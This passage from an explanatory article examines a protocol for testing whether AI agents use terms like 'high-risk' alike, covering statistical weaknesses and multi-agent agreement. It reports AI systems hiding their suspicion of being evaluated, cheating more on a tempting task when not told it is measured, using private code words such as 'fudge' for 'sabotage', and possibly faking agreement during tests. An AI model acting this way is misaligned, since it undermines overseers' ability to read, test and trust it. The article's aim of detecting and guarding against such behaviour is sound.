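When a developer tests many terms, the 95% confidence applies to each test, not to the resulting vocabulary as a whole. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 terms with 100 comparisons each, and the true contradiction rate is 1% for 100 of the terms and just over 5% for the other 900. About 74 of the first group and about 33 of the second will pass, so nearly a third of the certified terms will have contradiction rates above the 5% threshold.

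Most terms that pass falsely will have a disagreement rate only slightly above the limit. A term with a true disagreement rate of 10% would pass about once in 3,000 tests. A developer can also require more clean comparisons per term. Under the exact bound, raising the number from 59 to 194 would keep the chance of any false pass among 1,000 terms below 5%.

### Cases the rate leaves out

The formula ignores cases where one agent takes a side and the other stays neutral. Suppose at least one agent takes a side on 600 payments, but both do so on only 60 and agree on all of them. The term passes because the bound is 4.3% and the agents meet the 10% minimum, even though only one agent took a side on the other 540 payments. If the execution agent does nothing when it is neutral, the policy agent could find hundreds of payments missing from its report. A much higher minimum would reduce this problem.

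The choice of cases matters even when both agents always give a definite answer. Suppose the payments company handles 1,000 payments a day. Both agents call 10 of them high-risk, only the policy agent calls another 20 high-risk, and neither flags the remaining 970. The true contradiction rate is 2%, and a representative sample of 300 payments with six contradictions would give a bound of 3.8%. "High-risk" would pass, although the execution agent misses two-thirds of the payments that the policy agent calls high-risk.

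A larger sample would not change this result, because 2% is the true contradiction rate for that mix of payments. The developer would have to test more cases near the boundary, or calculate the rate only for payments that at least one agent flags, where it is 67% in this example. Finding boundary cases requires some idea of where the agents might differ, which the developer may not have.

An average can also hide disagreement in a rare context. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of "sensitive", which can mean different things in medicine and politics. They expect the term to fail if only one of the agents makes this distinction. But if political posts make up 5% of the cases and the agents contradict each other on 40% of those, they add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate of contradiction. The developer would have to test political posts separately to find the problem.

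### From one term and two agents to larger systems

The researchers point out that the protocol tests individual terms, so two agents could pass the tests for "high" and "risk" and still differ over "high-risk". Developers can test a fixed phrase like this as its own term, but they cannot test every sentence that agents might build from certified words.

Errors also accumulate when a decision depends on several terms. If agents escalate a post whenever any of five certified terms applies, a 5% contradiction rate for each term could lead them to disagree on up to 25% of decisions. The paper's result on reproducible conclusions covers only one term at a time.

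Agreement between pairs of agents gives weaker assurance about a group. Suppose agents A, B and C always take a side. If A and B contradict each other on at most 5% of cases, and B and C do too, then A and C can contradict each other on up to 10%. If B stays neutral on the difficult cases, the 10% limit no longer holds, because those cases don't count in B's test with A or in its test with C.

Testing every pair directly avoids this problem, but the full group can still fail to agree more often than any pair does. If each of 20 agents is the lone dissenter on a different 2.5% of the cases, any two of them disagree on only 5% of the cases, but all 20 agree on only half.

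Schoenegger and colleagues expect larger groups to require no structural changes, but warn that efficiency may suffer. The extra work could be modest if all the agents judge the same cases. Twenty agents that each judge the same 100 cases produce 2,000 verdicts per term, enough to compare all 190 pairs of agents.

### Agreement on the wrong meaning

Two agents can pass a test of whether they use a term alike because they make the same mistake. Any two of the models in Wang and Song's study would have passed this way on insults against individuals.

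The agents may also agree on a private meaning. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model used words like "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage". Two copies of such a model might agree perfectly about "fudge" while a person reading their messages misunderstood them. A developer can guard against both problems by also testing each agent against the verdicts of the person responsible for the policy. This again requires human coding, and the coders may disagree with each other.

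### Agents that suspect a test

The protocol also assumes that agents answer in a test as they would at work. An agent could agree during the test and switch to a different meaning later. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues thought systems at the time probably couldn't do this, because an agent would have to recognise the test, foresee the consequences of its answers, keep up the deception across cases and plan the later switch.

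Models now often meet the first of these conditions. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model may also not disclose its suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

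An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the agent's verdicts, and the evidence is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

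Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company said little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. In a small experiment described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), for example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task measured agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.

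None of these studies tested whether agents fake the meaning of a word. Still, Hsu and Arnesen's result is a reason for caution, because a list of cases followed by the question "Is this high-risk?" makes the purpose of the test obvious. To fake agreement, an agent would also have to predict its partner's answers, and the public log could help because it contains the partner's past verdicts. Developers could keep new verdicts sealed until both agents have answered and avoid reusing old cases.

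Test results can mislead even when an agent is honest, because the agent may judge more carefully when it sees one clearly written case at a time than when it works through a long stream of messages.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest random test times and held-back cases as possible safeguards for more capable agents. A developer could go further and use verdicts from ordinary work. At the payments company, the policy agent could routinely receive a random sample of payments that the execution agent did not flag. On the day with 1,000 payments, a sample of 100 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20 that the two agents judge differently.
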